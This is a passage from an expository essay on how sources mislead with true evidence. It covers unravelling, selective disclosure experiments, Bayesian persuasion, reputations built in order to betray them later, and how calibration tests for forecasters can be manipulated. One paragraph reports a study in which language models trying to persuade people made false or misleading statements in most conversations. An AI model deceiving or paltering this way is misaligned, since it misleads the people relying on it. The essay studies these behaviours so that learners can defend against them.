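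If Ruth had thought ten and twenty trials equally likely, the same report would have multiplied her odds by only 1.06. But the manufacturer could then run forty, and a source that knows what she expects can always try to exceed it. A public register in which companies had to list every trial before starting it would help her more, because she could look up the number of trials.

### Why silence should be bad news

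When Ruth counts the unmentioned trials as failures, she treats silence as bad news. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that if everyone does this, sources may end up disclosing all their evidence voluntarily, a result known as *unravelling*.

Suppose each maker of a migraine drug has one trial result, showing that its drug prevents 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 migraine days a month. All five results are equally common. A maker can publish its result or keep quiet, but it can't falsify it, and it wants buyers to think as well of its drug as possible. Buyers begin by assuming that a silent maker's drug is average and prevents two days a month.

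1. Makers with results of 3 or 4 publish them, because buyers would otherwise underestimate their drugs.
2. Silence now indicates a result of 0, 1 or 2, which is one day on average, so makers with a 2 publish as well.
3. Silence now indicates 0 or 1, which is half a day on average, so makers with a 1 publish.
4. Only makers with a 0 are still silent, and buyers know it.

No law forces the makers to publish. Unravelling requires that publishing costs nothing, that buyers know the evidence exists, and that they draw the right conclusion when they don't see it. If unravelling always worked, a manipulator who couldn't fabricate evidence would be unable to mislead Ruth, because she would assume the worst about anything he withheld.

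Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when a source may have no evidence. Suppose that half of the makers have never run a trial and can't prove that they haven't. Their drugs save two days on average, like everyone else's. Makers with a 0 or a 1 can now keep quiet and pass for untested. The silent group consists of the 50% of makers who are untested, the 10% with a 0 and the 10% with a 1, so the average silent maker's drug saves

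(0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 1) / 0.7 = 1.57 days

Makers with a 2 still publish, because 2 is more than 1.57. Makers with a 1 do better by staying silent, so unravelling stops partway. Buyers who understand this are right about silent makers on average, but they overestimate every drug whose maker has hidden a bad result and underestimate the typical untested drug.

Unravelling also fails if buyers aren't sceptical enough of makers who stay silent. If buyers kept assuming that silent makers' drugs were average, makers with a 0 or a 1 would never publish, even if every maker had run trials. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) describes several studies that found something like this. In a laboratory experiment by Jin and others in 2021, receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender showed them nothing, so senders with bad news learned to hide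 it. Field studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades also found that businesses concealed more than the theory predicts.

### Choosing the best evidence from a larger supply

Sources often have more evidence than they have room to present. A newspaper has limited pages, and an advertisement can mention only a few of a product's features. Farina and colleagues studied this case with 414 students at two New York universities. In each round, a computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability and drew balls from it, each marked with a letter.

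| Urn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The sender saw the urn's colour and all the balls, and could show the receiver some of them but couldn't lie about the letters on them. The receiver then stated a probability that the urn was red. She earned more if she was accurate, while the sender earned more the higher the probability she stated. Depending on the group, the sender could show either one ball or three, and had either exactly that many to choose from, ten, or fifty. Everyone knew these numbers.

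The theory predicts that senders will show their best balls and that receivers will allow for that selection. Suppose the receiver sees a single A. If it was the only ball drawn, the probability that the urn is red is 0.45/0.55, or 82%. If the sender chose it from ten, the probability is only 60%, because even a yellow urn produces at least one A in ten draws about 65% of the time. If he chose it from fifty, the A is almost no evidence of the urn's color, and she should stay at 50%.

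A single B drawn at random is weak evidence for the red urn, raising the probability of red to 56%. But if that B is the best of ten balls, none of them was an A, which almost never happens with a red urn, so the probability of red falls below 1%.

Psychologists call this the *weak evidence effect*. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, model it by supposing that a speaker chooses a statement *u* to maximise

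ln P(true state | *u*) + β ln P(desired state | *u*)

where P is what a listener would believe if she took the statement literally. If β is zero, the speaker only wants to inform. If β is positive, he also wants the listener to believe in his desired state, and a listener who knows this expects him to use his strongest evidence. In this model, weak evidence backfires only on listeners with that expectation. The three researchers tested this with a game called the Stick Contest, and their model fitted people's answers better than the alternatives did.

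In Farina and colleagues' experiment, most senders showed balls selectively. When they had only one ball, they showed it 66% of the time, although unravelling predicts at least 78%. When they could choose one ball from ten or fifty, they always showed one, usually an A. More than half of senders followed the predicted strategy exactly in at least 80% of the later rounds.

Receivers became more sceptical when the sender chose which ball to show, but not sceptical enough. When they saw an A that was the only ball drawn, they gave the red urn an 82% chance on average, which is exactly right. Their average answer fell to 64% when the sender had chosen the A from fifty balls. Farina and colleagues compared receivers with an ideal receiver who knew how the senders in the experiment actually behaved. With fifty balls, real receivers lowered their answers by only about two thirds as much as the ideal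 receiver did.

Some senders refused to take advantage of this. Farina and colleagues call them deception averse, because they showed their best balls when the urn was red but often their worst when it was yellow. Among senders who could choose three balls from fifty, about 17% did this. They earned 51 points per round on average, compared with 65 for those who always showed their best balls. Because of these senders, messages were more informative than the theory predicts. When senders showed one ball from fifty, the correlation between the urn's colour and an ideal receiver's answers was 0.38, while the theory predicts 0.06.

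Having more evidence to select from can also help the receiver. When senders could show three balls, this correlation was 0.73 if they had three to choose from, 0.82 if they had ten, and 0.39 if they had fifty. With ten, a sender with a red urn almost always has three good balls, so showing a poor one is a strong sign that the urn isn't red. With fifty, nearly every sender can show three As. A law requiring senders to show three balls would then change almost nothing, because nearly all of them already do.

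### Do people notice selective truths?

Receivers in the urn experiment were told how much evidence the sender had and what he stood to gain. Listeners usually have to work out the speaker's motive. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian model of how they might do so. Its example is an investigator, paid by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not.

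Fang and colleagues compared two kinds of simulated listener. A credulous listener assumes that the speaker is trying to inform her, while a vigilant one allows that he may be trying to persuade her. The credulous listener learned quickly from a cooperative speaker, but a persuasive one could easily mislead her. The vigilant listener took longer but recovered the truth more accurately, even from a speaker who only wanted to persuade.

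She managed this by considering what else the speaker could have said. If most patients had improved, the company's investigator would have said "most", so "some" suggests that most did not. She learns more slowly because she gives each favourable statement less weight. With the urns, an A drawn at random multiplies the odds of a red urn by 4.5, but an A that is the best of ten multiplies them by only 1.5, so a vigilant receiver would need three or four best-of-ten As to learn as much as from one random A.

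Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026), in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, tested people instead of simulated listeners. Participants played a game in which they guessed the size and position of a hidden rectangle from clues. Some clue providers were helpful, some chose clues at random, and two other kinds tried to mislead but could not lie. Participants learned from helpful providers nearly as well as an ideal Bayesian learner would, even if nobody had told them that the provider was helpful.

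Participants usually realised that the misleading providers were not helping them, but they had trouble working out how the providers were misleading them and what to do about it. Participants assumed that providers meant well unless explicit feedback showed otherwise, and even then they corrected their guesses less than Bayes' rule requires.

Since listeners correct so little for selection, a manipulator may not need to lie. In a randomised experiment, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025, *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*) found that falsehoods were no more persuasive than selected facts. This supports Schauer and Zeckhauser's suspicion that palters do a great deal of harm, although it doesn't show how common they are.

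*RCMN* (2026) describes a collection of 2,216 public claims from 2019 to 2025, nearly all of them misleading and many by politicians. Most did not involve outright fabrication, and about one in six misled by omission or selective presentation. This is only a rough indication, since the collection contains claims that somebody had noticed and checked, and may underrepresent subtler kinds of selection.

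Persuaders who are free to lie don't usually mislead with true statements alone. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) analysed 3,563 conversations in which a human or a language model tried to persuade someone to choose a particular answer. Language models made true but misleading statements in 37% of their conversations and false statements in 51%. For human persuaders, the figures were 25% and 49%. Only 1.4% of all conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones.

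The odds that a persuader succeeded were about 1.5 times as high in conversations with misleading statements as in those without them, but this doesn't prove that the statements caused the success. The judges who classified the conversations also agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. This disagreement would make a rule against misleading statements harder to enforce than a rule against false ones.

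### Persuading a judge who knows everything

In the last case, Ruth learns a source's rule completely and corrects for it perfectly. The first section described a buyer who did this and still bought many useless drugs. That example is based on a courtroom problem in Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

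The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses, but he must then report the outcome in full. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why. She would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and would convict 30% of defendants if it always revealed the truth.

The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation. Suppose it incriminates every guilty defendant and a fraction *x* of the innocent ones. When it incriminates someone, the judge's probability of guilt is

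0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*)

This probability is at least one half when 0.7*x* is no more than 0.3, so the largest *x* that still produces a conviction is 3/7. The investigation then incriminates all of the guilty, who are 30% of defendants, and 3/7 of the innocent, which adds another 30%. The judge convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows only 30% are guilty.

No other investigation would get the prosecutor more convictions. A Bayesian's posteriors must average to her prior, because otherwise she could predict which way the evidence would move her beliefs and should have moved them already. The judge's probabilities of guilt must therefore average 0.3. She convicts only when her probability is at least 0.5, so if she convicted more than 60% of defendants, the average would exceed 0.3. By the same argument, for any prior below one half, the share of defendants convicted can be at most twice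 the share who are guilty. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) points out that the prosecutor gains nothing from evidence if the prior is one half or more, because the judge would convict anyway.

Out of 100 defendants, the judge correctly convicts 30, correctly acquits 40, and wrongly convicts 30. She is right 70 times, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing evidence. The prosecutor has changed 60 of her verdicts without making them more accurate overall.

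The judge has no false beliefs about the evidence. Whenever she convicts, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the defendant is guilty, and half of the people she convicts are. Knowing the prosecutor's rule keeps her beliefs correct on average, but he can still influence her verdicts. She convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 50%, so he gives her just enough evidence to reach that threshold.

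The result doesn't depend on the tie at one half. If the investigation incriminated 40% of the innocent instead of 3/7, the judge would have a definite reason to convict. She would then convict 58% of defendants and be right 72% of the time. The evidence would help her slightly, but the prosecutor would still get most of the benefit.

She could do much better if she could bind herself to convict only when guilt was at least 95% probable. The prosecutor's best investigation would then incriminate about 2% of innocent defendants. She would convict 32% of all defendants and reach the right verdict in 98% of cases. Ruth could similarly refuse to buy any drug unless she was 95% sure that it worked. But she would have to keep to this rule even when she was 80% sure and would prefer to buy, and the manufacturer would have to believe that she would.

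The prosecutor is also bound, because he must choose the investigation in advance and report whatever it finds. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) explains that without this obligation, the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone, just as the buyer would ignore a sender not bound by a rule. The fifth outlet has no such obligation, but it may want readers to believe its next article, so the need for a good record could constrain it in place of a legal duty. In *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025), the judge has to infer the prosecutor's rule from a record of past cases, and the prosecutor lies least when that record has a certain limited length.

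## Can a source earn trust and then betray it?

Suppose Ruth gives the fifth outlet a 99% chance of being honest and a 1% chance of belonging to a manipulator. The manipulator plans to report exactly as an honest outlet would until the manufacturer launches its most profitable drug, and then to lie about that drug. Every report before the launch is equally likely from an honest outlet or a manipulator's, so its likelihood ratio is one, and after a thousand true reports Ruth still gives a 1% chance that the outlet belongs to a manipulator.

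She will do worse if she misunderstands how manipulators behave. If she expects a manipulator to lie half the time from the start, each true report doubles her odds that the outlet is honest. After ten true reports, her suspicion has fallen from 1% to about 0.001%, although the real risk has not changed.

During the Second World War, the Germans took control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept up its radio transmissions to Moscow. At first they sent some accurate and important information, presumably so that Moscow would believe a false message at a crucial moment.

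### When an enemy cashes in

Ruth can still learn something from a good record if a manipulator loses something by waiting. Sobel (1985) analyses this in *A Theory of Credibility*, where a receiver repeatedly takes advice from a sender who may be a friend or an enemy. A friend always tells the truth, while an enemy wants her to get things wrong. One lie exposes an enemy, so he has to choose carefully when to lie.

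In a simplified version, the choice depends on the stakes. Suppose the outlet will report on ten drugs, and Ruth gives it a 10% chance of being an enemy. An enemy earns nothing from true reports. When it lies, it earns the stake of that report multiplied by the probability Ruth gives to it being true. She then stops listening, so it earns nothing more.

If every report has a stake of 1, an enemy can't simply wait until the tenth to lie. If Ruth expected that, she would believe the first nine reports completely, and the enemy would earn more by lying in one of those. In equilibrium, the enemy expects to earn the same from a lie in any of the ten, so Ruth must trust each report equally. Only a friend tells the truth all ten times, and the chance that the source is a friend is 0.9, so her probabilities for the ten reports must multiply to 0.9. Each is therefore 0.9^(1/10), or about 99%. Her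 suspicion that the source is an enemy falls slightly with each true report, to about 1% before the tenth.

Suppose the tenth drug has a stake of 10. An enemy earns 9 by waiting for it and at most 1 by lying earlier, so it always waits. Nine true reports then leave Ruth's suspicion at 10%, because a good record is evidence of honesty only if a dishonest source would have had reason to lie earlier. The last stake doesn't have to be much larger than the others, since any stake above 1.11 makes the enemy wait in this example.

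Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, had people play a similar game for twenty rounds. In the main version, the fifth round counted five times as much as any other, and 20% of senders were computers that always told the truth. Human senders earned more the further the receiver's answers were from the truth. Receivers learned after each round whether the message had been true, and they knew that human senders lied about half the time overall.

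About 28% of the human senders told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth round, twice as many as the equilibrium predicts. They earned more than senders who used other strategies, because most receivers who had not yet seen a lie were not cautious in the fifth round. Telling receivers what the senders wanted made little difference the first two times they played, although the receivers learned something with more practice.

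Ettinger and Jehiel explain the results by supposing that about three quarters of participants reasoned coarsely. A coarse receiver takes "half the time" to mean that a human sender is equally likely to lie in every round. After four true messages, her probability that the sender is a computer rises from 20% to 80%, so she puts the chance of a lie in the fifth round at only 10%. But humans who waited until the fifth round to lie made up about 22% of all senders, slightly more than the computers. Unless many other humans also told the truth five times in a row, the actual chance of a lie in that round was close to one half.

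### Honest mistakes as cover

In Sobel's model, an enemy can deceive the receiver only once. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to senders whose information is unreliable. Suppose a financial journalist has private but imperfect information about a share. If she is dishonest, she can mislead her readers and profit by trading against them. Honest journalists make mistakes too, so a bad tip doesn't prove that she lied.

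Suppose an honest journalist is right 80% of the time. A dishonest one has equally good information but reverses her tip one time in ten, so she is right 74% of the time. Each wrong tip multiplies the odds that a journalist is dishonest by only 0.26/0.20 = 1.3, and each correct one lowers them slightly. A reader would typically need about 650 tips from the dishonest journalist, about 65 of them lies, to go from 10% to 99% sure that she is dishonest, even if he knew exactly how such a journalist behaves.

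Benabou and Laroque write that such people can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". In their model, these people still lose their reputations eventually, as readers' suspicion approaches 100%. It never reaches 100% because an honest journalist could have made the same errors through bad luck.

Readers may not know how skilled a journalist is, which makes deception harder to detect. *The Confidence Game* (2026), which models people delegating tasks to AI systems, treats honesty and ability as separate unknowns. An honest journalist with an accuracy of 74% and a skilled one who reverses a tenth of her tips at random will have the same error rate, so readers can't tell them apart by accuracy alone, however many tips they see. They would have to find out whether the mistakes were more common when the journalist stood to profit from them.

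Records can also leave out lies that nobody noticed. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, study a seller of refurbished phones with a public score. The score rises when the seller admits that a phone is faulty and falls when a buyer catches it hiding a fault. Undetected lies leave it unchanged. If the seller admits to a fraction *h* of its faulty phones, and buyers detect a fraction *γ* of its lies, the score settles around

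*h* / (*h* + *γ*(1 − *h*))

If a seller lies about half of its faulty phones and one lie in five is detected, its score would be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. Buyers who took this score as a measure of the seller's honesty would trust it far too much.

Arcaklioglu and Eksin find that a seller gains nothing by repeatedly building up its score and then exploiting it if the score changes slowly and conditions stay the same. The seller does at least as well by keeping its score at one level. In their simulations, these cycles benefited the seller when demand was seasonal, since it could save its lies for the busy months. If buyers know *γ*, they can work out *h* from the score. The seller then gains nothing by managing its score, and does best by being either always honest or always dishonest. But buyers may be unable to find out how many lies go undetected.

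### How a source spends its reputation

The enemy and the journalist always want to mislead. A health agency might want people to take precautions against an infection whatever the current risk, so it shares the public's interests when the risk is high but is tempted to exaggerate when the risk is low. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, work out how such an agency would manage its reputation over an unlimited number of periods.

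In one of their examples, the risk is high in a quarter of periods, and people want to take precautions only if they think a high risk is at least as likely as a low one. A trustworthy agency always warns them when the risk is high, but it also warns them in 20% of low-risk periods. An opportunistic agency warns them whenever this serves its long-term interests. After each period, everyone learns what the risk was.

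People should follow warnings as long as they expect false ones in no more than a third of low-risk periods. At exactly a third, a warning is right with probability 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3), which is one half. In the equilibrium that is best for an opportunistic agency, the agency's behavior depends on which of three regions its public reputation falls in.

| Reputation | What an opportunistic agency does when the risk is low | What the public does |
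|---|---|---|
| Region 1, low | Gives false warnings just often enough to leave the public undecided | Usually follows warnings, but makes the agency pay extra for a false one in later periods |
| Region 2, middle | Gives false warnings some of the time | Follows every warning |
| Region 3, very high | Gives a false warning every time | Follows every warning |

People in Region 3 are acting sensibly. Suppose the agency has a reputation of 95% and this falls in Region 3. The public expects false warnings in 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 100% = 24% of low-risk periods, so a warning is right 58% of the time and worth following. After a false warning, the reputation falls only to 79%, because a trustworthy agency might have given one too. Admitting that the risk was low would have made people certain that the agency was trustworthy, but its reputation is already so high that it would gain less from this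 than from the lie.

An opportunistic agency generally lies more often as its reputation improves. The more patient it is, the smaller Region 3 becomes, and its rate of false warnings approaches one third at almost every reputation. This is the rate it would choose if it had to commit to a rule in advance, as the prosecutor had to commit to an investigation. Concern for its reputation therefore restrains the agency but does little for the public, because people who follow an agency with this rate of false warnings are right 75% of the time, the same as if they never took precautions.

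Mathevet and colleagues also compare the reputations an agency could aim for. A moderately patient, opportunistic agency usually does better by imitating one that exaggerates in 20% of low-risk periods than one that exaggerates in 30%. The 20% standard is harder to keep, but under it an honest report makes the agency look less like an opportunist and can improve its reputation faster.

These results depend partly on the assumption that the best outcome an opportunistic agency can achieve improves with its reputation. Mathevet and colleagues found this to be true in every case they computed, but they don't prove it. There are also other equilibria, in which the public trusts the agency less.

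### Why a false reputation doesn't last

The opportunistic agency always lies more often than a trustworthy one would, so its reputation tends to fall and eventually approaches zero. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that this happens in a wide range of situations. In their basic model, one long-lived player faces a series of people who each act once. The player is either committed to a fixed way of behaving or an opportunist. If it is an opportunist, people almost certainly find this out in the long run, whatever the equilibrium. The theorem has four main conditions:

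- People see only noisy signs of the player's conduct, and any sign could follow any action.
- With enough observations, people could identify any fixed way of behaving from how often each sign appears.
- There is a single best response to the committed player, and an opportunist who received that response would want to behave differently.
- The player never changes from one kind to the other.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an opportunist could keep its reputation forever. People then could not distinguish its conduct from the committed player's, so they would expect the same conduct from both and respond accordingly. But their beliefs would have settled, so one more suspicious sign would hardly change them. The opportunist could therefore misbehave with almost no damage to its reputation, and would do so. Its conduct would then differ from the committed player's, and people would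 eventually notice.

If people can observe conduct perfectly and the committed player never lies, an opportunist can keep its reputation indefinitely, but only by not lying either. This doesn't protect Ruth if the stakes may rise later. In Cripps and colleagues' basic model, the stakes are the same in every period, so the player has no bigger opportunity to wait for.

The fourth condition also matters in practice. If a manipulator can buy an honest outlet, or a corrupt one can get a new editor, Ruth can never settle whether an outlet is honest. Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations depend on this kind of uncertainty.

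Their theorem seems to conflict with a result that Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1992. If people initially think a source might be committed to a rule they would trust, a patient enough source can do almost as well as if it were bound by that rule. In *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020), Fudenberg, Gao and Pei use a related argument for players who may or may not keep their word.

Suppose Ruth thinks there is only a 1% chance that an outlet is honest, and that honest outlets never lie. She follows a report only if she thinks it is at least 90% likely to be true. Whenever she rejects a report that turns out to be true, her probability that the outlet is honest rises by a factor of more than 1/0.9, because an honest outlet was certain to tell the truth and she had given the report less than a 90% chance of being true. Her probability can't exceed 100%, so if a dishonest outlet keeps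 telling the truth, she will reject at most 43 of its reports and follow all the others.

The two theorems are compatible because they concern different times. Fudenberg and Levine fix a source's initial reputation and show that the source does well if it is patient enough. Cripps and colleagues also fix its patience, and consider what happens after a very long time, when its reputation has fallen too low for that guarantee to apply.

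By then, the source may have most of what it wanted. If it values each report at 99.9% of the one before, its first 5,000 reports account for more than 99% of the total value, so it loses almost nothing if it is exposed after that. It would lose about 4% by wasting its first 43 reports. Later readers benefit from the record that exposes the source, but the readers who relied on it early have already been harmed.

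### Defences against delayed betrayal

A learner can try to deter betrayal by threatening never to trust a liar again. The ten-drug example assumed that Ruth would carry out this threat. But if the outlet is her only source on a subject, she harms herself by ignoring it. After a lie, the outlet can apologise and offer to report honestly, and both will be better off if she agrees. An outlet that expects her to agree has less reason to fear exposure. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) proves that the receiver always does worse, by some minimum amount, if the two sides can't stick to punishments they would both prefer to cancel than in the best equilibrium with such punishments. Ruth can make her threat credible by keeping other outlets to turn to.

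Ruth could also *limit the stakes* to what the outlet's record supports. In the ten-drug example, an enemy could expect to earn 9 by lying about the last drug. If Ruth risked no more on that report than on the others, the enemy would expect to earn only about 1, and the chance that the last report was false would fall from 10% to about 1%.

The drawback is that she gives up most of the benefit of a true report, and the report probably is true. At a suspicion of 10%, following the report is better on average unless a false one would harm her more than nine times as much as a true one would help her. She should probably take the risk with a headache pill, but not with a drug that might destroy her liver. At a suspicion of 1%, the limit is 99 times. If the outlet is waiting to lie about something important, no number of true reports about minor drugs will raise these limits. The rule also weakens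 an urgent warning from an honest source, because nobody has yet had reason to trust that source with anything so important.

Ruth may misjudge a source's incentive to lie if she considers only her own stakes. A false report about a drug for a rare disease may harm her as much as one about a drug that millions will take, but the manufacturer gains far more from the second. Limiting what the source can gain may be more effective. Benabou and Laroque conclude that restrictions on trading by insiders may be necessary where honesty is hard to verify. A journalist who can't trade a share has less reason to lie about it, but such a rule also binds honest journalists, and someone has to detect trades made through friends.

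*Unannounced checks* can deter a lie if they might catch it before anyone acts on it. Suppose a regulator checks a random fraction *c* of reports on publication. An undetected lie earns the outlet *G*, while a detected one earns nothing and costs it *F* in fines and lost future business. Lying doesn't pay if

*c* > *G* / (*G* + *F*)

If *G* is 9 and *F* is 36, checking slightly more than 20% of reports is enough. But an outlet about to close has no future business to lose, and if *F* is only a fine of 1, the regulator has to check more than 90% of reports. Checking old reports doesn't help against an outlet that has been honest so far, and the regulator has to pay for many checks that find nothing.

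The outlet must also not know which reports the regulator will check. Fudenberg and colleagues mention firms that face occasional inspections. If the fines and the risk of closure are high enough, a firm will supply good quality during an inspection, however little it cares about its future. In their model, the firm knows when it is being inspected, so the inspection doesn't restrain it in other periods.

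It also matters who knows when the results of checks will come out. Mathevet and colleagues describe Best and Quigley's proposal for reviews that report a sender's average honesty after long delays. The sender knows when the next review is due, but receivers don't. This arrangement can make the sender follow a rule almost as if it were bound to, but the rule is the one that suits the sender, as in the prosecutor example.

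Finally, Ruth could *conceal which reports matter most* to her. Suppose the enemy knows that one of the ten drugs has a stake of 10 and the others have a stake of 1, but never learns which one. Every report then has an average stake of 1.9, so the enemy has no reason to wait for a particular one. It expects to gain about 1.9 instead of 9, and the chance that it lies about the important drug, if Ruth still trusts it by then, is about 1%. Unlike a limit on stakes, concealment lets Ruth act fully on the important report.

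To keep the stakes secret, Ruth has to seem equally interested when she asks about minor drugs and important ones, and she can't tell an honest source what she most needs to know. The method fails if the source can work out the stakes without her help. A manufacturer usually knows which of its drugs will sell best, and may know this long before Ruth has heard of them.

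## What if the source knows how the learner will judge it?

Suppose the fifth outlet stops praising and condemning drugs, and instead prints the probability that each new one works. Ruth checks these forecasts once the regulator publishes its findings. Nobody at the outlet knows anything about drugs, but they know how she will check.

She might test for *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the drugs he gives a 70% chance of working do work, and likewise for every other probability he uses. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes a common procedure of sorting the forecasts into ten bins (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and comparing the middle of each bin with how often the event happened for the forecasts in it. An expert who knows the true probabilities will pass once he has made enough forecasts.

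Less useful forecasters can also pass a calibration test. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, describe a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another gives 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

### How to be calibrated without knowing anything

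The second forecaster knew how often it rains. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster doesn't need to know even that. They treat forecasting as a game against Nature, an imaginary opponent who chooses the data. If the forecaster can't randomise, Nature can keep his probabilities from matching the observed frequencies, for example by making a drug work whenever the forecast is below 50% and fail otherwise. If he can randomise, he can bring his probabilities as close as he likes to those frequencies, whatever the data. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, explain that this holds even if the opponent sees everything the forecaster does except the outcomes of his random choices.

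In one such method, the outlet uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each forecast it keeps a running error, which is the number of drugs that worked minus the number the forecast implied. Suppose it has said 40% about 20 drugs, of which 11 worked, and 50% about another 20, of which 4 worked. The running errors are 11 − 8 = +3 and 4 − 10 = −6, so 40% has been too low and 50% too high.

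The outlet can always find a neighbouring pair like this, or a forecast with no error, because 0% can never be too high and 100% can never be too low. If it finds a forecast with no error, it uses that one. Otherwise it picks one of the pair at random, favouring the one with the smaller error. In this example, it says 40% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3.

The squares of the two errors add up to 9 + 36 = 45. If the next drug works, the expected sum rises to 45.7, and if it fails, to 45.6. Neither outcome raises the expected sum much, because a success increases one error and reduces the other, and a failure does the reverse. If Nature had known that the outlet would say 40%, it could have made the drug work and raised the sum to 49. Because the sum grows slowly, the error per drug shrinks to a small remainder, which the outlet can reduce further by using a finer scale.

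Ruth can therefore learn little about the outlet's knowledge from its calibration. Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The refinement score measures how much outcomes vary among cases that received the same forecast. The first rain forecaster has a Brier score of 0, and the second has a score of 0.25, all of it from refinement.

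Ruth can also remove the calibration error herself by replacing each forecast with how often drugs given that forecast have worked so far. If 60% of the drugs to which a source gave a 90% chance have worked, she reads "90%" as 60%.

Ruth should still check calibration, because it limits how a source can mislead her. If the outlet is calibrated and she takes its figures at face value, her beliefs will be right on average. A manipulator can then harm her only by leaving out information, as the prosecutor did with his choice of investigation. But she should check calibration separately for each company. Suppose the outlet gives a 50% chance of working to each of 100 drugs, 50 from the manufacturer and 50 from its rivals. If 10 of the manufacturer's drugs work and 40 of its rivals' do, the outlet is calibrated overall, but its figure is far too high for the manufacturer's drugs and far too low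 for its rivals'.

### Why other tests have the same weakness

The Brier score helps Ruth compare forecasters, but she can't use a fixed score as a pass mark. If drugs were as unpredictable as coin tosses, an expert who knew this would score 0.25, and so would an ignorant outlet that always said 50%. She might look for a better test that experts always pass and pretenders fail.

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that no such test exists if it has to reach a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts. Suppose Ruth's test covers 100 drugs. It may use any rule, as long as a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. An ignorant forecaster who knows the rule can then also pass at least 95% of the time, whatever the results. The proof uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem:

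1. Treat the test as a game between the outlet and Nature. The outlet chooses a *theory*, which gives a forecast for each drug after every possible run of earlier results. Nature chooses the 100 results. The outlet wins if it passes the test.
2. Suppose Nature has to go first. It may choose the results by lottery, but it must announce the probabilities. The outlet then presents those probabilities as its theory. This makes it a true expert, so it passes at least 95% of the time.
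3. The minimax theorem says that in a game like this, where one side wins whatever the other loses and both may randomise, neither side loses anything by going first. The outlet can therefore guarantee itself the same 95% if it goes first.
4. This means that the outlet has a lottery over theories that passes at least 95% of the time against every possible series of results. It draws a theory from this lottery, and it needs to know nothing about drugs.

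The argument depends on the second step. Any lottery Nature might use could be the true theory, so a test that never rejects an expert must accept it.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, extended the result to tests with no fixed end. They consider tests that decide on each date whether to reject a forecaster, using only the data and predictions up to that date. If such a test is unlikely to reject a true expert, an ignorant forecaster can pass it. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008), they also show that if forecasters may propose any theory, no test is guaranteed to expose an ignorant forecaster within a number of periods fixed in advance.

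These theorems show that passing a test is weak evidence of knowledge, but they don't show that a pretender's forecasts are as useful as an expert's. They also concern a source's knowledge rather than its honesty, and a source that knows a great deal may still be waiting for the right moment to lie.

### Tests that a pretender can fail

The theorem no longer applies if Ruth drops one of its conditions. The simplest way is to compare rival forecasters. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple comparison will identify him, unless the other's forecasts are nearly the same.

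Suppose half of all drugs have a 90% chance of working and the rest have a 10% chance. An expert newsletter reports each drug's true chance, while the outlet gives every drug a 50% chance. Both are calibrated. For each source, Ruth multiplies together the probabilities it gave to the actual results, then takes the ratio of the two products. On average, each drug multiplies this ratio by about 1.4 in the expert's favour, so she would typically reach odds of 99 to 1 after about 13 drugs.

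The outlet can't get around this by randomising. If the newsletter's probabilities are correct, the outlet's product divided by the newsletter's has an expected value of 1, however the outlet makes its forecasts. The ratio can't be negative, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If the outlet copied the newsletter's latest forecasts, its own would be just as good.

However, the comparison works only if one of the two is an expert. If both are pretenders, it will still favour one of them. In 2008, Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a related test that checks whether each forecaster is calibrated on the occasions when the others made a particular forecast. They found that one version can stop several pretenders from all passing together, but it also fails some true experts.

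Ruth could instead *restrict the theories* she will consider. Suppose she considers only theories in which every drug of a certain kind has the same chance of working, independently of the others, and she asks the outlet to state that chance. After 1,000 drugs, she passes the outlet if its answer was within five percentage points of the share that worked. An expert would pass more than 99% of the time. But whatever lottery a pretender uses to choose his answer, there is some true chance for which he passes only about one time in ten, because the scale from 0% to 100% contains ten separate ranges that are each ten points wide.

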